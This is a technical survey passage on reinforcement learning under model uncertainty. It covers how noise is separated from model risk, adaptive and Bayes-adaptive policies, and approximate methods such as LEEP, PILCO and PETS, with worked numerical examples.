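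*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin toss, which is random to most people but partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is a decision about where to stop refining the model and not a property of the world. Each part still has a definite value once the decision maker has fixed the states, the possible models and the prior. But calling something noise only means that, within that set of models, more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

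Bickford Smith and colleagues add that even within a fixed set of models, the noise term only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. In simple examples with exact Bayesian updating, where the posterior was certain to converge to the truth, they found that the entropy split could give a badly wrong estimate of how much uncertainty would go away, though the errors shrank as the data grew. The owner of the untested machine has the same problem, since the estimated noise variance is 2.21 but the true one is 0.23 if X is 0.2 and 7.45 if X is 0.9. How much uncertainty more data can remove also depends on which data the decision maker plans to collect.

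### How well do practical estimators separate the two?

Exact updating is possible in the finite problems above but not in large neural networks, so researchers approximate the posterior. An ensemble trains several networks separately and treats them as a rough sample of models. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and treats each reduced version as a model. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that dropout's estimate of model risk provably does not shrink as data accumulate, and that no one had shown that an ensemble's does. Depeweg and colleagues found that the split between noise and model risk changed with the approximation. One setting of their method agreed well with a much slower reference method, while others, including the common variational approach, did not.

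*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that small ensembles cause a further problem for the entropy version. Suppose five networks are each completely sure of their answer. The total entropy is 0 if all five agree and 0.50 if one gives a different answer. It can fall between these values only if at least one network is unsure, and the formula counts that network's uncertainty as noise. When the networks are very confident, the noise part must therefore exceed the model part, whatever the true proportions. In the paper's image-classification experiments, larger networks were more confident, and the share due to model risk fell to about 20% for the largest. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the share.

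Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reported a more general failure. They split the uncertainty of twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared how the two parts ranked the images. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation was expected because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this could account for at most 0.45.

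Later work weakens this result but does not overturn it. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated the outcomes from known distributions, so they could calculate the correct posterior. The true noise and the true posterior variance had an average correlation of 0.42. For most of the 17 methods tested, the correlation between the estimates of noise and model uncertainty was at most 0.15 higher. But a weak correlation between the two estimates does not mean either is accurate. Depending on the method, the noise estimates had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.86 with the true noise. The model uncertainty estimates had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.69 with a target that also includes the predictor's own systematic error, which a later section covers.

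Noise is easier to separate from model risk when the training data contain direct evidence of noise. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the estimated noise had a correlation of 0.78 with disagreement among human annotators, while the estimated model uncertainty tracked the model's errors. The noise estimate tracked disagreement only on data that included labels for that disagreement.

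These benchmarks all test single predictions, so they do not show how well the same estimators would split the spread in a return that builds up over many steps into noise and model risk. In a finite problem, a Dirichlet posterior avoids the approximations but still requires a choice of prior. Valdettaro and Faisal found that this choice had a large effect on both the estimated values and the resulting policy in the sepsis problem.

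### What the split is for

Splitting the spread into noise and model risk does not change which policy has the highest posterior average return, since J depends only on averages. An owner who maximises J should turn down an offer of 2.50 for the machine, even though the return from running it has a standard deviation of 2.38. A later section discusses a different kind of objective, which penalises noise and model risk at different rates.

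The split is more useful for deciding whether to gather data. Tests can narrow only the model-risk part of the spread, and they are worth paying for only if they might change the decision. If the buyer offers 0.90, model risk is still 3.45, but running the machine is worth at least 1 for every X. No test result could make selling the better choice, so the owner should pay nothing for a test.

When the aim is to learn the environment, model uncertainty has often been a good guide to which data to collect, though it is not the ideal measure. Depeweg and colleagues had a program choose its own data in three small problems. Choosing by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy in two of them and made almost no difference in the third. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used pictures with many human labels each to calculate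 the model's avoidable error on every picture. Requesting labels for the pictures with the largest avoidable error worked less well than using standard scores such as entropy. The benefit of a new label depends on how it improves predictions across all pictures, and the picture with the largest error may be an unusual one whose label does little to improve predictions on the others.

The split can also help decide when a system should hand a case to a person. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule takes a weighted sum of the noise and the avoidable error, with at least as much weight on the avoidable error, and hands over the cases where the sum is too high. The weights should be equal if the aim is to limit the total loss on the cases the system keeps, and all the weight should go on avoidable error if only avoidable error matters. With current estimates, combining the two parts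 added little. On the two data sets where it could have helped most, it brought a method only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible rule than using the better of its two estimates alone.

A case may be worth handing over to a person even when its outcome looks like pure noise. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) notes that users of a decision-support system often have information the model lacks. For example, a doctor who can examine the patient may be able to predict an outcome that looks random in the recorded data. If nobody has such information and no affordable test would provide it, the decision maker can only accept the risk or choose a policy with less of it.

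## Should the policy keep learning while it acts?

A decision maker who cannot run a test beforehand may still learn during the run, since every action produces a new observation. Like a test result, an observation has value only if it can change a later decision. The machine's owner would gain nothing from these observations, even if the buyer's offer stayed open for as long as the machine works. Each time the machine survived, it would become more valuable to keep, and a breakdown would leave nothing to sell, so the owner should either sell at the start or never sell, whatever the offer.

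An *adaptive policy* bases its actions on the current state and on what it has observed during the run, while a *memoryless policy* uses only the current state. If the decision maker knows the true model, the best memoryless policy is as good as any adaptive one, but otherwise the best adaptive policy can have a much higher J(π) than the best memoryless one.

### A guessing game

An agent has to label a picture. It believes the right label is "shirt" with probability 0.6 and "coat" with probability 0.4. It guesses until it is right, each wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the discount factor is 0.9. There are two models, one for each label, and the true one stays the same throughout.

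Suppose a memoryless rule picks the right label with probability q on every guess. A wrong guess costs 1 and leaves the agent where it started, so the expected cost C satisfies C = (1 − q)(1 + 0.9C), which gives C = (1 − q)/(0.1 + 0.9q).

| Rule | Cost if "shirt" is right | Cost if "coat" is right | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
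| Guess "shirt" with probability 0.56 each time | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

"Shirt" would be the best choice if the agent had only one guess. When it can guess repeatedly, always choosing "shirt" is the worst rule in the table, because if the first guess is wrong, every later guess is wrong too. An agent without memory does not know that it has already tried "shirt", so it can switch to the other label only by choosing at random. The best memoryless policy may therefore have to randomise, which is never necessary when the model is known. In this game, it must randomise whenever the discount factor is above about 0.18.

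Ghosh and colleagues derived the general solution for any number of labels. With memory, the best policy tries the labels from most to least likely. Without memory or discounting, the best policy chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of the belief in that label, which gives 0.55 and 0.45 here.

Planning with the mean model leads to the worst rule. In that model, each guess of "shirt" has an independent 0.6 chance of being right, so always guessing "shirt" looks optimal, with an average cost of 0.625. The true average cost is 4.0, because a second guess of "shirt" fails whenever the first one did.

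### Adding the belief to the state

To find the best adaptive policy, we can make the belief part of the state, as Bellman proposed. The result is the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. Its state is a pair (s, b), where s is the physical state and b is the current distribution over models. The value of the best policy satisfies

V(s, b) = max_a [ r(s, b, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

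The reward r and the transition probabilities P are averages under the current belief:

P(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ b(M) P_M(s′ | s, a)

Once the agent has seen the next state s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(M) = b(M) P_M(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, b, a)

If the rewards are also uncertain, the update must include the probability of the observed reward. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses the same construction to learn from fixed data, with a belief over dynamics instead of a single transition model.

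The averaged probabilities are those of the mean model, but they apply to only one step. The next step uses the averages under the updated belief. Similarly, the machine's Bellman equation held only when we updated the machine's value after it survived. With a Dirichlet belief, each update adds 1 to the parameter of the observed outcome.

In the guessing game, the belief starts at (0.6, 0.4), and a wrong guess of "shirt" changes it to (0, 1). A memoryless policy treats these two situations the same way, but in the new process they are different states with different best actions, so the agent no longer has any reason to randomise. Lee and colleagues point out that a policy that depends only on the pair (s, b) is equivalent to one with a memory of the whole run. The belief contains everything the run has revealed about the model.

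The agent's own choices do not bias this belief. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Whiteson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the policy's action probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule, because the policy depends on the observed history and not on the hidden model.

The Bellman equation also determines how much the agent should explore. An action that yields little reward now but reveals a lot has a high value only if it improves later decisions enough to make up for the lost reward. Fellows and colleagues conclude that the best policy reduces uncertainty only as far as doing so raises the expected return, so it needs no separate exploration bonus.

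We can also describe this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. The full state is the pair (M, s), where M is drawn from the posterior at the start and stays fixed, and the agent sees only s. Ghosh and colleagues call this the *epistemic POMDP*, because M is hidden only by the agent's lack of knowledge. Their zoo robot, for example, can see the whole map but is not sure how to read it. The standard way to solve a POMDP is to replace the hidden part of the state with a belief about it, which here gives the Bayes-adaptive process again.

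The two names have different emphases. Much earlier work on Bayesian reinforcement learning studied agents that keep learning over many runs. Ghosh and colleagues score a single run after the data have been collected, so exploration must gain back the reward it gives up before that run ends. Methods designed to explore thoroughly can therefore score poorly on their measure.

An exact solution requires finding a best action for every possible history. Fellows and colleagues say this is infeasible for all but the simplest problems. The next section covers the approximations.

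### Policies that are optimal in training but fail later

Ghosh and colleagues played the guessing game with real pictures from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images with ten labels. They trained DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, on 10,000 of the images and allowed up to 20 guesses per image. The trained policy chose the same label at every step, so on a new image it was either right at once or wrong 20 times in a row. Two variants did as well as this policy on the training images and better on new ones. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

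Their theoretical results show how large such failures can be. Suppose an action called "switch" earns 1 per step in model A and loses c per step in model B, while staying put earns nothing. If B has a probability of 1%, always switching has a 99% chance of being optimal. But if c is greater than 99, always switching has a negative average return, and even acting at random does better.

Another of their constructions has two equally likely models and two risky actions. Each risky action earns 1 in one model and loses 2 in the other, and a third action earns 0. The optimal policy in either model uses a risky action at every step, yet the best memoryless policy never takes one and earns 0. An adaptive policy that sees its rewards can try one of the risky actions, at an average loss of 0.5, and find out which model is true. It then earns 1 per step, which at a discount factor of 0.9 gives a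 total of −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5. An agent that knew the model from the start would earn 10.

If the policy has no memory, where it randomises also matters. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of paths with the goal at either the far left or the far right end. A failed attempt returns the agent to the start. With ten forks on the way, the best memoryless policy picks a direction at random at the first fork and keeps turning that way, so half of its attempts succeed. Choosing at random at every fork succeeds, on average, once in 1,024 attempts. Even a 5% chance of a wrong turn at each of the nine later forks lowers the success rate from 50% to about 32%. Entropy regularisation, a common technique that rewards a policy for being random, can fail in this way because it ignores where the agent is uncertain. In certain goal-reaching problems, though, it is equivalent to averaging over a particular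 posterior.

LEEP, short for "linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP", is intended to make a policy randomise where that is useful. It draws several overlapping samples, with replacement, from a set of video game training levels. It treats each sample as a model from the posterior and trains a separate policy on it. LEEP then forms a combined policy by taking the highest probability that any separate policy gives each action and rescaling these probabilities to sum to one. During training, each separate policy is penalised for differing from the combined one. Where the separate policies favour different actions, the combined policy randomises among them.

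This design follows from a lower bound on the combined policy's average return over the sampled models. The bound is the average return of the separate policies, each in its own model, minus a constant times their average disagreement with the combined policy. High returns in the separate models are therefore useful only if one policy can imitate all the separate policies that earned them.

The researchers tested LEEP with four policies on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They chose four games in which earlier methods had done much worse on new levels than on the training levels, and trained on 200 levels of each. LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard method, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. When trained on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO ended up worse than a random policy, but LEEP did not. Training the four policies without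 the penalty helped less, and so did averaging them instead of taking the highest probability.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four samples only crudely approximate a posterior. LEEP's policies are also memoryless, so these results show the benefit of randomizing in better-chosen places, but not the larger benefit that memory brought in the guessing game. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) extended the argument to learning from a fixed data set and to policies that change during the run. Its algorithm, APE-V, uses an ensemble of value functions as a rough posterior and adapts the policy as evidence comes in.

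### When the data cover only one option

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of adaptation in a problem with two slot-machine arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.5. The other has an unknown payout probability, and the data contain no pulls of it. The agent gets 100 pulls and sees the result of each.

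In an ensemble of models trained on the data, predictions differed little for the arm in the data and about ten times as much for the unseen arm. A cautious agent subtracts a penalty proportional to this difference from the predicted reward. If the penalty is high enough, the agent always pulls the familiar arm and earns about 0.5 per pull, however good the other arm is. The Bayesian agent has no penalty and can use its history, so it tries the unseen arm for a while before it commits to either. It earned much more than the cautious agent when the unseen arm was better, and slightly less when that arm was worse, because it had used some pulls to test it.

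Suppose the belief about the unseen arm's payout probability is uniform between 0 and 1. Either arm then pays 0.5 per pull on average, so every memoryless policy has an expected total of 50. An adaptive policy that pulls the unseen arm ten times and keeps it only if it pays at least six times is not quite optimal, but its expected total is 60.2. An agent that knew the payout probability from the start would average 62.5.

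| Payout probability of the unseen arm | Always the familiar arm | Ten trial pulls, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 46.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 79.1 |

The trial loses about 3 in reward if the arm is poor and gains about 29 if the arm is as far above average as the poor one is below it, because the agent can drop a bad arm after ten pulls but keep a good one for all 100. The benefit of learning depends on how many pulls remain. With one pull left, learning has no benefit. With two, the agent does best to try the unseen arm and stay with it only if it gives a reward, which raises the expected total from 1 to 1.08.

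Ni and colleagues also prove that in some problems with similarly one-sided data, the Bayes-optimal policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin. The slot machines favour adaptation, however, because the agent sees the result of every pull immediately and no pull does lasting harm. The uniform belief also gives the unseen arm an even chance of being the better one. If people had avoided that arm because they knew it was bad, a prior that ignored this would make trying it look more attractive than it is.

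### Does memory help in larger problems?

The same researchers built NEUBAY, an algorithm that uses simulated runs to train a policy with memory. Each run uses one model from an ensemble of 100 throughout, as the fixed-model objective requires. In one experiment, they replaced the policy with a memoryless one and retuned the mix of real and simulated data for it. The scores below are averages over simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and a strong reference policy about 100.

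| Tasks | With memory | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping robots, D4RL benchmark (12 data sets) | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| Running and hopping robots, NeoRL benchmark (9 data sets) | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Robotic arm (3 data sets) | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (4 data sets) | 43.2 | 1.3 |

Memory helped a great deal in the maze and moderately for the arm and D4RL. It did not help in NeoRL, where the data come from more predictable policies and cover fewer situations, possibly because an ensemble trained on such narrow data poorly predicts what the agent might find elsewhere. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from learning about the environment rather than from other uses of memory. The researchers also tuned their settings using returns from the true environment, which a decision maker with only a fixed data set could not do.

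An agent can also adapt by planning again at every step. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RefPlan, a method that starts from a policy trained on fixed data and improves it during the run. A neural network turns the observations so far into a belief about the dynamics. The planner samples several possible dynamics from this belief, simulates many action sequences under each, and gives more weight to those with higher predicted returns. It then averages the resulting plans, takes the first action and repeats the process. The paper compares RefPlan with LOOP, an earlier planner that penalises disagreement between models but does not update a belief.

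In one experiment, the robots started from positions that were unusual in the training data. With one original policy, a two-legged walking robot scored 109 from the usual positions but 65 from the unusual ones. LOOP raised this to 86 and RefPlan to 93. RefPlan had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations of robot and original policy, though in two of these it beat LOOP by less than half a point.

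Jeong and colleagues then changed the environment by disabling a joint of a running robot or changing the ground. The original policy was already adaptive, but planning improved it further in all five cases. With a disabled joint, the average return rose from 5,295 to 6,088 with LOOP and 6,190 with RefPlan. On a steep slope, it rose from 2,123 to 3,245 with LOOP and 6,238 with RefPlan. In four of the five cases, LOOP alone achieved more than two-thirds of RefPlan's improvement, so most of the benefit in those cases came from replanning rather than from the belief. Extra computation does not explain RefPlan's advantage, at least in unchanged environments. When LOOP got 16 times its usual number of simulations there, it still scored lower than RefPlan in all six comparisons, although the difference was at most 0.3 points in two of them.

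Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that standard tests for offline learning rarely measure whether a policy improves as it gains experience. They propose letting the policy keep its memory over several runs in the same environment and reporting the return of each run. They also want data sets in which good actions are rare or missing, since a policy has little left to discover if the data already show what works. They argue more broadly that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, training should preserve some probability of trying uncertain actions. If training nearly eliminates an action, the policy may never learn that it is a good one.

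### When adaptation is impossible or unwanted

In some runs, the policy has no chance to use what it learns. A doctor who gives a patient a single dose cannot use the response to choose that dose. The same is true of longer runs if the results come too late or if a mistake ends the run, as a breakdown does for the machine. In these cases, the best adaptive policy does no better than the best memoryless one, so the decision maker can use the simpler memoryless policy.

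In medicine, there may be time to learn but limits on how. A policy can adapt without experimenting, for instance by changing a treatment after an unexpectedly weak response. A hospital that forbids experiments could restrict the policy to treatments that doctors already use often and still let it update its belief from how the patient responds. J already includes the expected harm to the patient from a risky trial, but it doesn't include the patient's right to refuse one, and it is computed from a belief that may be wrong. For safety-critical uses, Ni, Derman and colleagues suggest bringing back the penalties for uncertainty that NEUBAY leaves out. In the position paper, Ni and colleagues likewise accept that some caution may be necessary, and they note that a cautious policy can still revise its decisions as evidence comes in.

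Adaptive policies are also harder to check in advance. A memoryless policy for the 752-state sepsis problem is a list of 752 entries, which a committee of doctors could read. An adaptive policy may need a different action for every history, and 20 steps with two possible outcomes each produce more than a million possible histories. Reviewers can inspect the updating rule or simulate the policy in many models, but they cannot read everything it might do. Short adaptive plans, such as "guess 'shirt', then 'coat'", are an exception because they can be read in full.

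If adaptation is banned, the decision maker can still use the two-level objective to look for the memoryless policy with the highest average return. But that policy may have to randomise, and a hospital may find it hard to justify choosing treatments at random outside a clinical trial. The objective can also be used to measure how much each restriction reduces expected performance. In the guessing game, giving up memory raises the expected loss from 0.4 to 0.89, and giving up randomness as well raises it to 4.0. With the slot machines, banning the untested arm gives up at least 10 of the roughly 60 units that an adaptive policy could expect to earn.

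## How is a policy computed for many possible models at once?

The machine's owner has only two policies, so they can calculate J for each and compare them. This quickly becomes impractical in larger problems. The sepsis problem has 752 states and 25 treatments, so the number of memoryless policies that never randomise has more than a thousand digits. The sampling method described earlier can estimate J for any one of them, but finding the best one is hard. When the model is known, *dynamic programming* methods such as value iteration avoid this search by building up each state's value from those of neighbouring states and improving the action in each state separately. This no longer works when the model is fixed but unknown.

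### Why dynamic programming fails

Putting the machine's average value of 2.56 into the averaged Bellman equation gives 2.15. Repeating the substitution gives 1.97, then 1.89, and eventually 1.82, the mean model's value. A program that runs value iteration on averaged probabilities therefore converges without any sign of error, but to the value of a machine whose X changes every period.

The choice of actions is also wrong. Suppose a patient has disease A or disease B, each with probability 0.5. Treatment 1 stabilises 90% of patients with A and 10% of those with B, and treatment 2 does the reverse. A stabilised patient then gets one of two drugs, each of which cures only one of the diseases.

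| Policy | Cured if the disease is A | Cured if it is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1, then the drug for A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Treatment 1, then the drug for B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Treatment 2, then the drug for A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Treatment 2, then the drug for B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Dynamic programming starts with the last decision, which here is the drug for a stabilised patient. But neither drug is better until we know which treatment came first, because a patient stabilised by treatment 1 probably has A. With the averaged probabilities, all four policies appear to have a cure rate of 0.25, although they actually differ.

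More generally, the benefit of giving action a more probability in state s depends on the sum

Σ p(M | D) × n_M(s) × Q_M(s, a)

Here n_M(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s in model M, and Q_M(s, a) is the expected return in M from taking a in s and then following the policy. With a single model, n_M(s) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best, and each state can be treated separately. With several models, n_M(s) determines how much weight each model gets in s, and it depends on the policy's actions in other states.

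### How hard is the exact problem?

According to Benyamine and colleagues, Steimle and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding the best policy for a finite set of weighted models is NP-hard if the model stays fixed. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

A puzzle about switches shows why computing a policy for many possible models is hard. The puzzle has 100 switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 60 is on". Solving it means setting the switches so that every condition is met, and no known method is fast on all such puzzles. The puzzle becomes a policy problem if each condition is turned into a model and all the models are equally likely. In the model for the condition above, a run visits switches 4, 17 and 60 in turn, and the policy sets each switch when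 the run reaches it. The run ends with a reward of 1 as soon as one switch's setting fits the condition, or with a reward of 0 if none of the three does.

Each model is trivial by itself. But the state is only the number of the current switch, so a memoryless policy has to treat each switch the same way in every model. Without discounting, the policy's average return is the fraction of the conditions it meets. A fast way to find the best memoryless policy would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

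If the environment redraws the model at every step, the difficulty goes away. Only the averaged probabilities matter then, and Benyamine and colleagues note that dynamic programming solves the problem efficiently. (A later section covers which other objectives allow this.)

Hardness results concern the worst case, so particular problems may still be solved well. They explain why practical methods optimize an approximate objective or find only a policy that no small change can improve.

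Solving each sampled model separately is easy, but combining the solutions may not give the policy with the highest average return. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (Masini, Viscardi and Baccini, 2026) computes the optimal policy for each sampled model but doesn't combine them. It uses the resulting distribution over optimal policies to decide when an agent that is still learning should change its policy. This distribution describes how uncertain the best policy is, but leaves out how much return is lost by choosing the wrong one. For the machine, it would give selling a probability of 5/9 and running 4/9, although running has the higher average return.

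### Correcting the mean model's value

An early practical method, from Delage and Mannor (2010), calculates a policy's value in the mean model and adds a second-order correction based on the posterior variances and covariances. The correction uses the same kind of approximation as the formula for the gap between the posterior average and the mean model's value. The method then changes the policy step by step in the direction that raises the corrected value.

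The program never has to sample a model, but Valdettaro and Faisal note that the approximation is accurate only when the remaining uncertainty is small. Under the uniform belief, the approximation gives the 2.22 calculated earlier for running the machine, so an owner who relied on it would wrongly accept an offer of 2.30. After eight trials with four survivals, the corrected value is 1.93 and the true average is 1.95, and the correction covers 83% of the gap between the uncorrected value and the true average.

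The size of the error is hard to judge from the result alone. After three survivals in three trials, the corrected value of 4.56 is close to the true 4.60 only by luck, because the next term in the expansion would by itself lower the estimate by 0.54.

### Following the gradient with fresh models

Valdettaro and Faisal avoid the expansion by sampling. Their algorithm describes the policy by one number z for each state and action, and turns these numbers into probabilities:

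π(a | s) = exp(z_sa) / Σ exp(z_sa′)

The sum runs over all actions a′ in the state. Every setting of the numbers gives a valid policy, including policies that randomise, which the best memoryless policy may have to do. In their experiments the algorithm starts from the mean model's optimal policy, softened so that the preferred action has a probability of 0.9 in each state. It then repeats four steps:

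1. Draw a batch of models from the posterior.
2. Solve the Bellman equation exactly for the current policy in each of them.
3. Average the values over the models and the possible starting states, and calculate how this average would change with each z.
4. Move every z a small distance in the direction that raises the average, and discard the models.

This works because the exact value is a smooth function of the policy's probabilities. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J.

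The machine is a small example of this. If each batch is a single value of X, five batches in nine move the policy towards selling, because X is below 5/9. The other four move it towards running, and by more, because the gain from running is larger in those models. The average change is proportional to 2.56 − 2, so over many small steps the policy moves towards running.

A simpler program would draw some models once and optimise the policy for that sample, but the policy can then overfit the sample. For example, suppose the owner draws one or two values of X, picks the option with the higher average value in the sample, and uses that average as a forecast.

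| Models in the fixed sample | Average forecast | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| The whole posterior | 2.56 | 2.56 |

This is the optimizer's curse again, but the errors come from the computer's random draws instead of the data. The owner chooses between only two policies. With hundreds of states, a policy can fit a small sample of models in many more ways, so the sample must be larger. Drawing new models at every step removes this bias because no batch is used twice.

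Even with fresh models, the program can still stop at a local optimum, a policy that is better than all similar policies but not the best overall. Suppose disease A has a probability of 0.6 in the treatment example. Treatment 1 followed by the drug for A then cures 54% of patients, while treatment 2 followed by the drug for B cures 36%. A program that starts near the second policy will stay there, because changing only the treatment or only the drug lowers the cure rate to 4% or 6%. Starting from the mean model's policy helps in this case, because that policy already favours treatment 1 and the drug for A.

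The method is also limited by computing time, because each step solves a linear system for every model in the batch, which is slow when there are many states. Using smaller batches or keeping each batch for several steps reduces this time. Valdettaro and Faisal also found that with plenty of data, their policy could be slightly worse than the mean model's. They recommend calculating each policy's average performance over the posterior and using the better one.

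### One controller for many linear systems

In some control problems, an algorithm can replace the small gradient steps with larger ones that it calculates directly. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) studies systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus noise. Costs are quadratic, so doubling the deviation quadruples the cost. The policy multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K, the *gain*, to get the control. The goal is to find the gain with the lowest average cost over a set of sampled systems. Roboticists use "domain randomization" to mean training one policy on many variants of a simulator. The average has the same form as J, although an engineer may choose the range of variants instead of deriving it from data.

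For a single known system, policy iteration alternates between calculating the long-run cost of the current gain and using that cost to calculate a better gain. With many possible systems, it calculates the cost in each system separately, then solves one equation for a shared gain. That equation weights each system's contribution by how widely its state varies under the current gain. These weights play the same role as the visit counts n_M(s) above, and they cancel out when there is only one system.

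A system with one state variable, x, is enough to show the steps. The control is u = Kx, and the next state is ax + u plus noise with variance 1. The cost per period is x² + u². The coefficient a is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability.

| Gain K | Cost if a = 0.5 | Cost if a = 1.5 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62, optimal for the mean model (a = 1) | 1.40 | 6.22 | 3.81 |
| −1.22, after one full step | 5.22 | 2.70 | 3.96 |
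| −0.92, after half a step | 2.24 | 2.78 | 2.51 |
| −0.86, the best shared gain | 2.00 | 2.95 | 2.47 |

The mean model's gain barely controls the system with a = 1.5, so that system's state varies widely. It therefore dominates the equation, and the full step overshoots. A step that is too long can even make one of the systems unstable, so that its state grows without limit and the average cost is infinite. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie therefore take only part of the full step. They prove that, from any gain that stabilises all the sampled systems, a short enough step keeps them all stable and, under a smoothness condition, also lowers the average cost. To prove that the method reaches the best gain, they also assume that the cost is flat only at that gain. They expect this to hold when the systems are not too different.

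The method was tested on an inverted pendulum whose mass and length could each differ by up to 25% from their nominal values. With 50 sampled systems, the method moved almost straight to the best gain from one starting point. From another, near the edge of stability, it first moved away from the edge and then turned towards the best gain.

This method uses the same 50 sampled systems throughout, so it could overfit them. The risk is small here because the policy has only two numbers. But the stability guarantee covers only the sampled systems, and the true pendulum might not resemble any of them closely enough.

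### Carrying a probability distribution forward

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) handles continuous states and nonlinear dynamics, where there is no finite list of probabilities to learn and no linear system to solve. It models the change in the state after each control with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The possible functions agree closely near the data and spread out elsewhere.

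To score a policy, PILCO starts from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the initial state and calculates the distribution of the next state, accounting for both the spread of the current state and the uncertainty about the function. The result is usually not Gaussian, so PILCO replaces it with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, which is called *moment matching*. It repeats this for every period and adds up the expected costs. Every step has an exact formula, so PILCO can also calculate the gradient, which is how the total cost changes with each policy parameter. It uses the gradient to improve the policy, tries the new policy once on the real system, adds the new data and starts again.

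PILCO used very little data for its time. It learned to swing up and balance a pendulum on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience, at least ten times less than earlier methods that also learned from scratch. In simulation, it learned to ride a unicycle in about 20 attempts and then stayed upright in about 93% of 1,000 test runs.

The calculation has two sources of error besides the risk of a local optimum. One is the Gaussian shape, which cannot represent a pendulum that will fall either left or right. Deisenroth and Rasmussen say this approximation usually overstates the uncertainty. The other is that PILCO treats uncertainty about the function much like noise, as if the model were redrawn in every period. Suppose the predicted movement of a cart is wrong by the same unknown amount in every period, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. After 25 periods, the error in its position has a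 standard deviation of 25 mm. Treating the errors as independent would give only 5 mm.

Even so, treating model uncertainty as noise was much better than ignoring it. When Deisenroth and Rasmussen used only the average function, without the uncertainty about it, the program failed to learn the pendulum task in simulation. The data from the first attempts contained no states near the goal, and the program made confident but useless predictions about those states.

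### Simulating runs with an ensemble

Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets and do not suit abrupt changes such as a foot hitting the ground. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network trains on its own resampled version of the data and predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variance represents process noise, and the differences between the networks represent model uncertainty.

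The PETS algorithm plans at each step instead of learning a policy in advance. It proposes many sequences of future actions, simulates each one 20 times, and concentrates further proposals around the sequences with the highest average reward. It then takes the first action of the best sequence.

PETS has two versions. The first keeps one network for each simulated run, which corresponds to a fixed model, and the second picks a network at random at every step, which corresponds to a redrawn model. For the machine, with enough networks drawn from the uniform belief, the first version would give 2.56 and the second 1.82. Keeping one network per run also makes it possible to separate noise from model risk, because runs that share a network differ only through noise.

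Chua and colleagues compared these versions with each other and with other ways of carrying uncertainty forward, including moment matching, on four simulated control tasks. The choice between the versions made little difference, probably in part because PETS plans again at every step and learns from new data after every trial, so an error in the long-run forecast seldom lasts. The kind of model mattered more. Ensembles of networks that predicted a variance did best on all the tasks except the simplest, and a single network without a variance did worst. The finding about the versions may not carry over to a decision maker who has to choose a policy once from a fixed data set.

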